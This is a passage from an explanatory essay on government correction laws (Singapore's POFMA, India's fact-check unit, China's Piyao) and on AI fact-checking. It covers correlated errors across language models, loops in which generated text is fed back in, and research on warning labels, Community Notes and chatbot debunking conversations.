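If Mill Road were in Singapore, a minister could order the resident to add a notice to the post saying that it contains a false statement and linking to the government's account of the beams. The resident's words would stay up. If the resident refused without a reasonable excuse, they could face a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

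The POFMA Office, which administers the law, publishes a count of the orders. Its *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) covers 92 cases:

| Order | What it requires | Number issued |
|---|---|---|
| Correction Direction | The person who made the claim adds the government's notice | 146 |
| Targeted Correction Direction | The platform shows the notice to users who saw the claim | 39 |
| General Correction Direction | Platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies carry a notice to everyone | 5 |
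| Stop Communication Direction | The person stops communicating the claim | 0 |
| Disabling Direction | The platform blocks access to the claim in Singapore | 0 |
| Access Blocking Order | Internet providers block a site in Singapore | 5 |

In practice, then, POFMA is mostly a system of compulsory annotation, but it can still hurt a publisher financially. The government can label a site a "Declared Online Location" if three of the falsehoods it carried first appeared within six months, and its owner is then barred from profiting from it. In March 2026 a minister also ordered The Online Citizen, an independent news site, to publish a correction in *The Straits Times*, the country's main English-language newspaper.

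The government's main defence is that falsehoods spread quickly and tend to reach more people than facts, including people who never saw the original post, as the digital ministry, MDDI (2026), argued in a joint statement with the Ministry of Law. The argument is strongest in an emergency. Of the 38 POFMA cases between 2020 and early 2023, 21 concerned COVID-19. The researcher Carol Soon found online support for corrections during the pandemic, according to The Straits Times' *Five years of Pofma* (2024).

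Ministers are also accountable in ways that a chatbot's operator isn't. They sign the orders, the government publishes its reasons on its Factually website, members of parliament can ask questions, and recipients can go to court. When the government ordered East Asia Forum, an academic site based in Australia, to carry a correction in January 2025, POFMA Office (2025) explained that readers could read both versions "and draw their own conclusions", which readers of Google's rewritten headlines could not do.

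The courts have rarely overruled ministers, however. Singapore Law Watch's *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* describes 17 applications to ministers to change or cancel orders. Thirteen failed, and three led to changes because the recipients couldn't comply for technical reasons. Eight of the unsuccessful applicants appealed to the High Court, which dismissed six of the appeals in full. One applicant withdrew, and the Singapore Democratic Party, an opposition party, won part of its case in 2021. The government then issued a new order to correct the falsehood.

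That record could mean that ministers choose their cases carefully, or that the law gives judges few grounds to object. Under POFMA, a statement is false if it is "false or misleading, whether wholly or in part", on its own or in context. The International Commission of Jurists' *Dictating the Internet* (2021), a critical review by a body of judges and lawyers, calls this definition vague and circular. It argues that courts, not ministers, should first decide whether a statement is a false claim or an opinion. It also points out that the law permits orders to prevent a loss of public confidence in the government.

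### Who receives the corrections?

The International Commission of Jurists reported 83 uses of POFMA in its first two years, most of them against opposition politicians, government critics and independent media. Asia Sentinel's *Singapore’s ‘Fake News’ Law* found that 35 of 100 uses targeted opposition parties and figures. Asia Sentinel has a stake because the government blocked its site under the law. Soon similarly noted that false statements appear in many parts of the internet but that the government generally acts against prominent political figures and activists.

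Some people and sites receive orders repeatedly. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Singapore 2025* records a ninth order against Kenneth Jeyaretnam, leader of the opposition Reform Party. In April 2026 an opposition MP, Fadli Fawzi, asked why The Online Citizen had to publish its correction in a newspaper. MDDI (2026) replied that the site and its affiliated pages had a history of publishing falsehoods and had received 25 Correction Directions in six years. Those 25 make up about one in six of all Correction Directions in the official count.

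These figures show who gets corrected but don't measure whether the corrections were wrong. Government critics may make more false claims about the government than its supporters do, and The Online Citizen did not challenge most of the orders it received. A fair test would check whether ministers also corrected equally prominent false claims that flattered the government, but none of these counts includes that comparison.

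Many of the orders concern the government itself. Ministers have ordered corrections to claims about police conduct, the methods used in executions and the salary of the then prime minister's wife, who ran a state-owned investment company. In 2020 they ordered a correction to a video by the news outlet New Naratif about the scope of POFMA, the law behind the orders.

The order that sent The Online Citizen to *The Straits Times* concerned how the government had appointed the Attorney-General, according to the Ministry of Law's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2026). The Attorney-General defends POFMA orders in court, as in the Singapore Democratic Party's case. So a minister ruled on a claim about the government's own appointment of an official, and anyone who challenged the ruling in court would have faced that official's department.

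Three days later The Online Citizen received another order, on the instructions of the home affairs minister. The site replied in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) that it had drawn inferences from parliamentary answers, laws and patterns of enforcement. It published the notices as the law required but added that "compliance does not constitute agreement". Inferences are hard to classify, and whoever classifies them also decides whether the law applies. For example, "The council has known for years" might be an accusation that can be checked, or a conclusion that the resident drew from the council's silence.

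POFMA can also apply to people who report what others have said. Asia Sentinel quotes judge Andrew Phang's remark that the government's reasoning could "drastically reduce the category of news that can be reported". A journalist who accurately reports a whistleblower's allegation may have to publish a notice that the article contains a falsehood.

An AI system could spread these corrections well beyond Singapore. A search about a disputed claim may return the government's Factually page, and a system that treats government websites as reliable would repeat the page's verdict to readers not covered by any correction order. Those readers might not learn that the government was correcting a claim about itself.

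### India's fact-check unit

India tried to make platforms responsible for enforcing the government's version. An April 2023 rule let a government fact-check unit mark online content about the central government's business as "fake or false or misleading". A platform that left such a post up risked losing its legal protection from liability for what users wrote. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media organisations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court.

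Two judges disagreed about the rule in January 2024. Gautam Patel wanted to strike it down, objecting that it made the government the judge of claims about itself. Neela Gokhale wanted to keep it, reasoning that it targeted known falsehoods and left satire and criticism alone. In March the government gave the job of checking those claims to the fact-checkers at its Press Information Bureau, and the Supreme Court suspended that decision the next day. On 20 September 2024 a third judge, Atul Chandurkar, sided with Patel because he found the rule's terms vague and saw no reason to police claims about the government online but not in print. The court then struck the rule down.

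The ruling took away the unit's legal force, but the Press Information Bureau still posts verdicts on claims about the government, and readers can weigh them as they would any other official denial. An AI system that rated the Bureau as a top source could give those verdicts back some of their force without any new law.

The government has also used another power to send platforms takedown notices, through an online portal called Sahyog, for content that officials consider unlawful. Platforms that don't comply again risk losing legal protection. The Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to the portal in September 2025. A takedown notice doesn't have to offer readers a correct version, so it can leave them with less information than the fact-check unit would have.

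### China's rumour-refutation platform

China opened a national rumour-refutation platform, Piyao, in August 2018. The state news agency Xinhua hosts it under the direction of the country's internet regulator. Piyao gathers denials from government departments and state media, and the public can report rumours. When Piyao launched, Reuters reported that it used AI to identify rumours. Finding a rumour is much easier than establishing that it is false, and Piyao leaves that judgment to official bodies.

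A case from Wuhan shows the danger, although it involved the police, not Piyao. On 30 December 2019 the doctor Li Wenliang warned former classmates in a private chat that seven patients had SARS. Police made Li sign a statement that the message was false. The message was strictly false, because the patients had a new virus related to SARS, but the warning was sound and hospitals needed it. In late January a commentary published by China's Supreme People's Court argued that the public might have benefited from believing such a "rumour", and in March Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand.

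A system that checked Li's message against official statements in early January would have labelled it false. A careful human checker who looked only at the word "SARS" would have done the same. Official sources are least reliable in the first days of an emergency, when the argument for quick official corrections is most persuasive.

### Governments that set terms for AI answers

Some governments now regulate what chatbots tell their users, including the corrections they write. China's rules of August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a technical standard published in February 2024 sets tests for this. Developers need at least 500 questions that their model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They need another 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. It may refuse no more than 5% of these,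 so it can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

The United States has used its purchasing power instead. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers the LLMs that federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Its "ideological neutrality" principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of "ideological dogmas".

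The order doesn't regulate the chatbots that companies sell to the public, and a supplier can satisfy much of it by disclosing its instructions to the model. Such disclosure would have been useful in February 2025, when xAI told Grok to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. But the government wrote the definition of neutrality, named its opponents' ideas as the example of bias, and decides whether a supplier has complied. One that fails to comply can lose its contract and have to pay to decommission its system.

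In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It asked for things such as a summary of how the model works and a way for users to report bad answers, but didn't supply a list of correct answers.

The choice of suppliers also shows how much depends on the buyer's judgment. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler. In August the campaign group Public Citizen and others urged the budget office to keep it out of federal agencies, arguing that it failed the order's tests. In September the government's purchasing agency announced a deal to offer Grok for 42 cents per agency.

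Vaccines would be a hard test of the order. A chatbot that tells a federal employee that vaccines don't cause autism gives the answer the research supports, but the CDC's official version is that this claim isn't evidence-based. The order's criteria include "scientific inquiry" and objectivity, which favour the research, but the official judging the answer would work for the same administration that rewrote the CDC's page.

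## What is the risk of relying on a few systems to correct public claims?

A Singaporean minister's correction order applies in Singapore, and anyone who objects to it knows which minister to blame. A handful of companies now run AI systems that correct claims for readers in most countries. People who worry about this usually argue as follows:

1. A few systems will supply most of the corrections that people see.
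2. People will believe them.
3. The systems will make many of the same mistakes, because they learn from similar data and look up similar sources.
4. The companies that run them can change the answers for every reader at once.

If all of this is true, a mistake or a bias could reach millions of people on the same day. It could go unnoticed for a long time, because any other system people consulted would repeat it. The evidence that systems share mistakes is much better than the evidence that everybody will rely on the same few systems. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which LLMs answered questions, judged statements or wrote articles, so it bears only indirectly on annotation and replacement. The exception is an experiment in which people read a chatbot's verdict beside a headline, which resembles annotation.

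Relying on a few systems to correct public claims makes people more likely to be wrong about the same things, even if each person is wrong no more often. Imagine that 100 checkers each serve 1% of a town, and that each is wrong about 10% of claims, independently of the others. On any one claim, about 90% of residents get the right answer, and the rest can learn it from a neighbour. If a single checker with the same error rate serves the whole town, each resident is still wrong about 10% of claims, but everybody is wrong about the same ones. In a referendum on repairing Mill Road bridge, the 100 checkers would mislead about a tenth of the voters on the state of the beams, while the single checker would have a 90% chance of misleading nobody and a 10% chance of misleading everybody.

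### How few systems?

A few systems already dominate the correction of claims on X, and the same company supplies both main kinds of correction. X's own accounts write more than half of the Community Notes that readers see, and Grok answers far more people than the notes reach. Wack and Warren found that 84.4% of the 29,294 posts in their sample had no Community Note, and only 3.3% had one on display. Grok answered 30,390 queries about the same posts, or about thirty for every post with a displayed note. The sample includes only posts that somebody had asked Grok about, so Grok was bound to look important in it.

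Outside X, people's sources of political information are much less concentrated. According to surveys cited in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is asked. About 65% come across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Most people also still hear about politics from news outlets, friends and campaigns.

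It is also cheap to build a new checker. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes an experiment with two fact-checking chatbots whose web searches cost about 48 cents per participant. But both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.1, and the researchers point out that few companies can afford to build and host such models. Many separate fact-checking services could therefore run on the same model.

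### When is it reasonable to defer?

It often makes sense to believe a source that is right more often than you are. Suppose a resident judges 70% of claims about local infrastructure correctly and an AI system gets 90% right. If the resident has no information that the system lacks, overruling it will usually replace a right answer with a wrong one. Some philosophers conclude that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons, a position called preemptionism.

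Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, takes this argument seriously but rejects it for AI. An AI system's answer may not account for something the user knows, and the system's good record makes users assume that it does. The system also shows few of the signs, such as hesitation, that help people spot an unreliable human expert. If it gives a verdict without reasons, users who drop their own reasons are left with none.

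Lange's alternative is to treat the system's answer as one reason among others. Users should normally defer, but should hold back in four situations:

- the claim lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

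A resident who has read the second inspection report, which lists 11 cracked beams, shouldn't defer to a note based on the first. If enough people followed Lange's rules, they would catch some of a dominant system's mistakes. But readers can use their own evidence only if they can see that a claim is disputed, and a reworded post hides the dispute. Looking for a system that disagrees helps only if the systems make different mistakes.

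People sometimes accept a chatbot's verdict when they shouldn't. He and colleagues had 705 Americans rate their trust in political headlines, check them with a chatbot and rate them again. When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by about one point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called a true headline true. When it wrongly called a false headline true, trust rose by less than half a point. Participants could see the chatbot's sources and ask it as many questions as they liked, but many still believed its mistakes.

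Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, attribute this kind of mistake to the fluency of LLMs. A search engine returns several documents for the reader to compare, while an LLM gives one finished answer, so people can feel that they know something without having judged anything. They also argue that LLMs don't track truth at all. That claim is far more contentious, but their point about readers doesn't depend on it.

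*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 2,144 people, which found that LLMs are less persuasive when people see them as politically biased. A system that obviously took sides would therefore lose some of its influence, so a mistake that nobody associates with politics may be more dangerous.

### Five checkers or one?

Asking several systems and taking the majority answer seems an obvious protection. The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes more reliable as the group grows. If five independent checkers are each right 90% of the time and must answer true or false, the chance that at least three are wrong is

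10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.86%

Five copies of one checker are all wrong together 10% of the time, exactly as often as one copy. Real systems fall somewhere in between. A simple way to model this is to assume that on a share *r* of claims the five behave like copies, and on the rest they err independently. Then *r* is also the correlation between any two checkers' errors, and

chance of a wrong majority = *r* × 10% + (1 − *r*) × 0.86%

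| Correlation between errors, *r* | Wrong majorities per million claims | Of these, all five checkers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,600 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 31,400 | 25,000 |
| 0.39 | 44,200 | 39,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The last column matters most for how quickly people find mistakes, because a dissenting answer could prompt somebody to look again. When checkers err independently, nearly every wrong majority has at least one dissenter, but when their errors have a correlation of 0.39, nearly nine in ten wrong majorities are unanimous.

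That 0.39 is a real measurement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine LLMs from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. A fact-checking system does much the same when it compares a claim with its evidence. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of judges:

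effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would predict. The right answer was the one most of 100 people chose, and people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the errors are debatable. But human annotators on the same kinds of task were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on Kohli's measure.

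*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but better ones may not be more independent.

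*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), over twice as often as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a mistake shared by all the models. When a public claim is corrected, the official source serves as the answer key, and it can also be wrong.

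A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

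A user could instead ask a second chatbot from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often that fails. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

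In their tests of 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 10% of false claims, the formula predicts that both will accept 4.2% of them at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower. The measured benefit was less consistent and depended on the method used to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another. This share varied from 0.5% to 29% between pairs, largely because some models were more accurate, so a user would do better to choose an accurate second model than one from a rival company.

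Variety does help if somebody selects for the right kind. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models compose their answers by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for variety gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This is a useful gain, but five independent checkers would make about one-twelfth as many mistakes as one.

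"Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (Goldman, 2001) argues that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, ten thousand of them provide no more evidence than ten. A second opinion adds evidence to the extent that the person giving it would have noticed if the first was wrong. Five chatbots that find the same outdated inspection report likewise provide no more evidence than one, even if their models are very different. None of these studies measured the effect of shared search results, which could make systems agree more often on right answers as well as wrong ones.

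### When a wrong correction comes back

A wrong correction can also come to look independently confirmed. Suppose a platform's system relies on an outdated report and adds a note to the Mill Road post saying that 4 beams are cracked, when the true number is 11. A local website repeats the note. Another company's system retrieves the article and treats it as confirmation, and a developer later trains a new model on both pages. The figure now appears to have three sources, but all of them derive from the same report. Parts of this loop already exist, since Grokipedia cites Grok's conversations and ChatGPT cites Grokipedia.

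*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) tested the middle of the loop, where LLMs write articles and then read them as source material. Liu paired each of 12 facts with a false version and had four LLMs write short articles about them over five rounds. Each writer received 12 items, of which six gave the false version and two the true one. From the third round, in one branch of the experiment, two of the 12 items were articles that the same LLM had written in the previous round. In the other branch, outside material replaced those two articles.

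| Final-round articles (96 in each branch) | Outside material only | LLM's own articles returned |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contained it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorsed it | 22 | 14 |
| Adopted the true version | 25 | 22 |

Recirculating the articles made the false claim slightly more common but made the LLMs less likely to endorse it. One of the facts was that a NASA briefing took place in Washington. With recirculation, all eight final articles mentioned Houston as a possible location without rejecting it, but none said that the briefing was there. Such wording could get past a checker that looks only for false assertions. For example, "Some reports put the number of cracked beams at 4" is true, but it still gives the next writer the wrong number.

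The loop raised the number of articles containing the false claim only from 85 to 92 out of 96. The number was already high without the loop because Liu had supplied three false accounts for every true one. Six of the seven additional articles came from a single model, Kimi-K2.6. Liu also didn't retrain the LLMs, so they didn't learn from the articles.

A second test is more worrying because it suggests that mistakes are hard to withdraw. Liu edited the false detail out of earlier articles, for example by changing "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location", and had LLMs write from the edited versions. The detail came back about as often as before, because the outside material still contained it. Similarly, if a platform deletes its wrong note about the bridge, that won't remove the figure from websites that copied it.

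The retraining part of the loop has so far had more theory than experiment. In Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, four economists and computer scientists model people who each start with one imperfect piece of information. People repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and with the answer of an AI system, which learns from what people believe:

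new AI answer = *ρ* × (old AI answer) + (1 − *ρ*) × (weighted average of people's beliefs)

The researchers model a society where everyone eventually agrees, and compare that consensus with the plain average of all the original information. A developer who updates the system slowly can choose weights that bring people closer to that average in a wide range of societies. When updates are too fast (*ρ* is too low), no choice of weights does so reliably, because the system learns from beliefs that already contain its own earlier answers and give too much weight to the largest group. Replacing several local or specialised systems with one global system also makes people worse informed on at least one subject.

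No new information arrives in this model. In a real town, an engineer can inspect the bridge again, and one good inspection can outweigh any number of copied articles. The result is therefore most relevant to subjects nobody is still investigating.

### Why let people be wrong?

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument for leaving seemingly mistaken opinions in circulation. An opinion that the authorities suppress may be true, and Mill wrote that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." The opinion may also be partly true and supply what the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is false, people who never hear it defended forget why the accepted opinion is right.

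Mill argued that people may act on an opinion that could be wrong because others remain free to contradict it, and that an opinion deserves more confidence once it has survived such challenges. An operator that admits it may be wrong meets this condition if it adds a note and leaves the resident's count of 11 beams visible, but not if it rewrites the post, because that removes the words that contradict the operator. Mill accepted that there is nothing to be said for the wrong side in geometry, but a count of beams depends on who inspected the bridge and when, so the next inspection can overturn it.

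In "Epistemic Paternalism" (1991), Goldman argued that withholding information can sometimes be right if it leads people to more accurate beliefs. For example, judges often keep a defendant's past convictions from jurors, who might give them too much weight. This is the best philosophical defence of replacing claims, but it depends heavily on who controls the information and whether people have other sources. Courts publish their rules of evidence, and lawyers for both sides know what the jury hasn't heard and can appeal. Someone whose post a platform has silently reworded has none of these protections.

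Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, found that agreement can do harm even when nobody suppresses anything. In his 2007 model, scientists choose between an old method and a new one that is slightly better. Each uses whichever method currently looks better and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. Results from the old method give no information about the new one. If an early run of bad luck puts everyone off the new method, nobody ever discovers that it is better.

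If a new method does badly at first by chance, scientists who all see one another's results may all give up on it. When each hears from only two others, results spread slowly, and somebody usually keeps testing the method long enough to discover that it works. The sparser network takes longer to agree but is right more often. Zollman later used stomach ulcers as an example. A large study in 1954 found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

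A correction system that quickly convinced everyone that 4 beams were cracked could have a similar effect, because nobody would press the council for a second inspection. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor showed in 2017 that sparse networks do better in this model only when learning is hard, for instance when there are few scientists, little data and almost no difference between the methods. Connections may matter even less among AI systems. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) let groups of small LLMs exchange views on factual claims and found that how they were connected did little to predict the group's final view. Some groups confidently agreed on falsehoods under every arrangement.

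### The value of a common answer

A single widely trusted source can be very useful. A town will struggle to decide whether to repair a bridge if half its residents believe that 4 beams are cracked and the other half believe that 11 are. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google argue that well-calibrated AI systems could improve collective as well as individual decisions, but warn that poor ones could erode people's own skills.

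One source is also easier to correct. A single correction reaches everybody who relies on it, while a hundred local websites with different wrong figures need a hundred separate corrections. Journalists and researchers also have a strong reason to watch a system that everybody uses. X users, for example, caught the instruction to Grok that protected Musk and Trump. But this advantage depends on the operator letting outsiders see enough to find a fault and then fixing it, and Grokipedia's months without corrections show that an operator may not.

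Accuracy can also matter more than independence. A single system that is wrong about 0.5% of claims makes fewer mistakes than a majority vote of five independent checkers that are each wrong about 10%. Requiring several checkers would then give people less accurate answers overall, but a better chance of noticing the remaining errors.

### Would competition help?

No company has a monopoly on chatbots. Competing companies have a reason to expose one another's mistakes, and dissatisfied users can switch. But competition also gives companies a reason to tell customers what they like to hear, which for many is their own side's views.

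He and colleagues made one of their chatbots lean left and the other right by changing its instructions and the news sites it could search. In their second study, participants chose which chatbot to use. Most liberals (88.8%) and moderates (75.4%) chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. On X, Republicans already favour Grok.

Commercial models differ politically too, but most of the variety that competition has produced so far comes from one company, xAI, which makes Grok. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), the default answers of every model except Grok won more approval from liberals than from conservatives. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Sweden's 2026 election, found that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took fairly similar positions, while GPT was more neutral and Grok differed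 on several questions about migration, crime and gender.

Before the US midterms, the research studio Convovo forced two models to name a candidate in nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol the Democrat in 97%, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. Convovo used the developer interface and told the models not to hedge, while the consumer apps refused to answer the same question. A voting recommendation also isn't a factual claim, so the result doesn't show that the two models would correct factual claims differently.

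Sorting can also happen within a single chatbot. The Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations switched on and off. With memory on, its answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The result is preliminary and the shift is tiny, but two neighbours could receive slightly different answers from the same company without knowing it.

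Sorting may do little harm on plain questions of fact. The two chatbots in He and colleagues' studies gave the right verdict on 80% to 91% of headlines, depending on the study, the chatbot and whether the headline was true, partly because both had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. Correct verdicts moved people's trust in the right direction even when the chatbot had the opposite political leaning, though slightly less for true headlines that suited the other party. Left-wing and right-wing residents who asked different chatbots about Mill Road bridge would probably get the same answer about the number of beams. They would be more likely to get different answers on whether the council had "known for years", because that verdict depends on which documents and accusations a system gives weight to.

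*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that companies could build models that people on both sides trust. If one company did, most people might choose its model, and the town would again rely on a single checker.

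## Do corrections change beliefs, and do they cost trust?

Corrections matter only if readers take notice of them, and most do. An accurate correction usually makes people somewhat less likely to believe or share a false claim, and an inaccurate one can persuade them that a true claim is false. The studies behind these findings tested warning labels, notes and conversations with chatbots, all of which leave the original claim in view, and none tested replacing the claim with new wording.

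### Warning labels

In 2023 Cameron Martel and David Rand reviewed the experiments on warning labels, which typically show people a mix of true and false headlines, some with a label such as "False". According to He and colleagues, who summarise this work in their study of politically slanted chatbots, labels usually reduce people's belief in false headlines, their trust in them and their willingness to share them. Corrections rarely make people believe a false claim more strongly, as researchers once feared they would.

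Fact-checkers' labels reduce belief in false headlines even among people who distrust fact-checkers, though by about half as much as average. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, cite surveys in which half of US adults and 70% of Republicans called fact-checkers biased. Martel and Rand (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants and found that labels cut belief by 27.6% on average and sharing by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. So if 40 in 100 people would believe a false headline without a label, about 29 would believe it with one, or about 35 in the group with the least trust.

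Survey participants get paid to look at headlines, and they usually rate them right after seeing the label. People scrolling through a feed give headlines less attention. Corrections can also lose their effect within days or weeks, according to research cited in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a study of fact-checks about the Olympics.

### Do notes stop posts from spreading?

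Researchers can use Community Notes to study real behaviour because X publishes the notes and anyone with access to its data can count reposts. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) collected the repost histories of 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They matched posts that had a public note with similar posts that didn't, and compared how fast each group was reposted before and after the note appeared.

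Suppose that reposts of the matched posts without notes fell from 100 an hour to 50 as people lost interest, while reposts of the posts with notes fell from 100 to 20. Without the notes, reposts of those posts would presumably have fallen to 50 too, so the notes cut reposts by 60%. The paper's actual estimate was 61.2%, compared with 62.0% in an earlier version.

Slaughter and colleagues found a smaller drop in reposts, of 46%. They started from 40,074 posts for which contributors had proposed notes. They compared each post that displayed a note with a weighted mix of other posts that had matched its repost curve until the note appeared. The two teams thus used different comparison groups, and they may also have averaged over different periods. In Chuai and colleagues' data, the effect grew from 36.3% in the first hour after the note to 67.4% in the twelfth, so the length of the follow-up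 alone can change the result considerably. Neither team could run a true experiment, because X doesn't assign notes at random.

The estimates are close on a more useful measure, the share of all reposts that notes prevent. Chuai and colleagues put it at 14.9%, and Slaughter and colleagues at a little over 11%. The average post with a note got 1,792 reposts in its first 36 hours and would have got about 2,222 without the note.

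*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no drop in engagement that could be attributed to the notes. Engagement with misleading tweets fell after X expanded the programme, but engagement with fact-checked tweets that weren't misleading fell in parallel. The study compared averages before and after the expansion rather than following individual tweets around the moment a note appeared, so it could easily have missed an effect that began after most people had reposted.

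Notes also embarrass some authors into deleting their posts. Chuai and colleagues estimate that a displayed note raises the odds of deletion by 94.3%. If 10% of authors would have deleted a post anyway, about 18% would delete it with a note. A study that the University of Rochester helped run found a smaller effect, with authors 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes stayed private. Deletion stops a false post from spreading but also removes the note, so people who saw the post earlier are less likely to see the correction.

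The effect on reposts is weaker for the posts on which a correction would do the most good, namely those from accounts with many followers and those about politics or health.

Fewer reposts don't prove that anyone changed their mind. A reader may decline to repost the Mill Road claim because the note makes sharing it look foolish, but still believe that 11 beams are cracked.

### How late the notes arrive

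In Chuai and colleagues' study, the median post waited 18.1 hours for its note. Posts that received notes got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median delay close to the 15 hours that other studies report, but an average of 65.7 hours, because some notes take many days.

For posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median delay of 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. AI can shorten the wait for a draft, but Purnell found that raters took about as long to reach a verdict on AI notes (a median of 6.0 hours) as on human notes (6.3 hours).

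This limits how much AI drafting can help. If a system drafted a note the moment a post appeared and raters then took their usual six hours, the post would already have had about half its reposts. By a rough calculation, cutting the rest by 61.2% would prevent about 31% of the total, twice what notes achieved in 2022–24. Chuai and colleagues estimate that displaying every note two hours after the post would prevent 52.3%, while notes that came after more than 24 hours would make no detectable difference. Reaching 52.3% would require volunteers to vote faster or notes to be published on fewer votes, and fewer votes would let more bad notes through.

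### Conversations with an AI

The largest effects on belief come from chatbots that argue with people one-on-one. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 talk them through the evidence against it. Belief fell sharply, and the drop lasted at least two months. Psychologists had often assumed that evidence does little to change such beliefs, so the result raised the question of whether the facts had persuaded people or something else had, such as the AI's politeness or apparent neutrality.

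Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two further experiments with 2,193 people to find out. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at about 80 on average. The researchers removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Model | Average drop in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation, with facts and arguments | GPT-4 | 10.9 points |
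| Same, with instructions to inform and not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| Same, with much shorter answers | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Same, after a warning that the AI would try to change people's minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Attempt to persuade without evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
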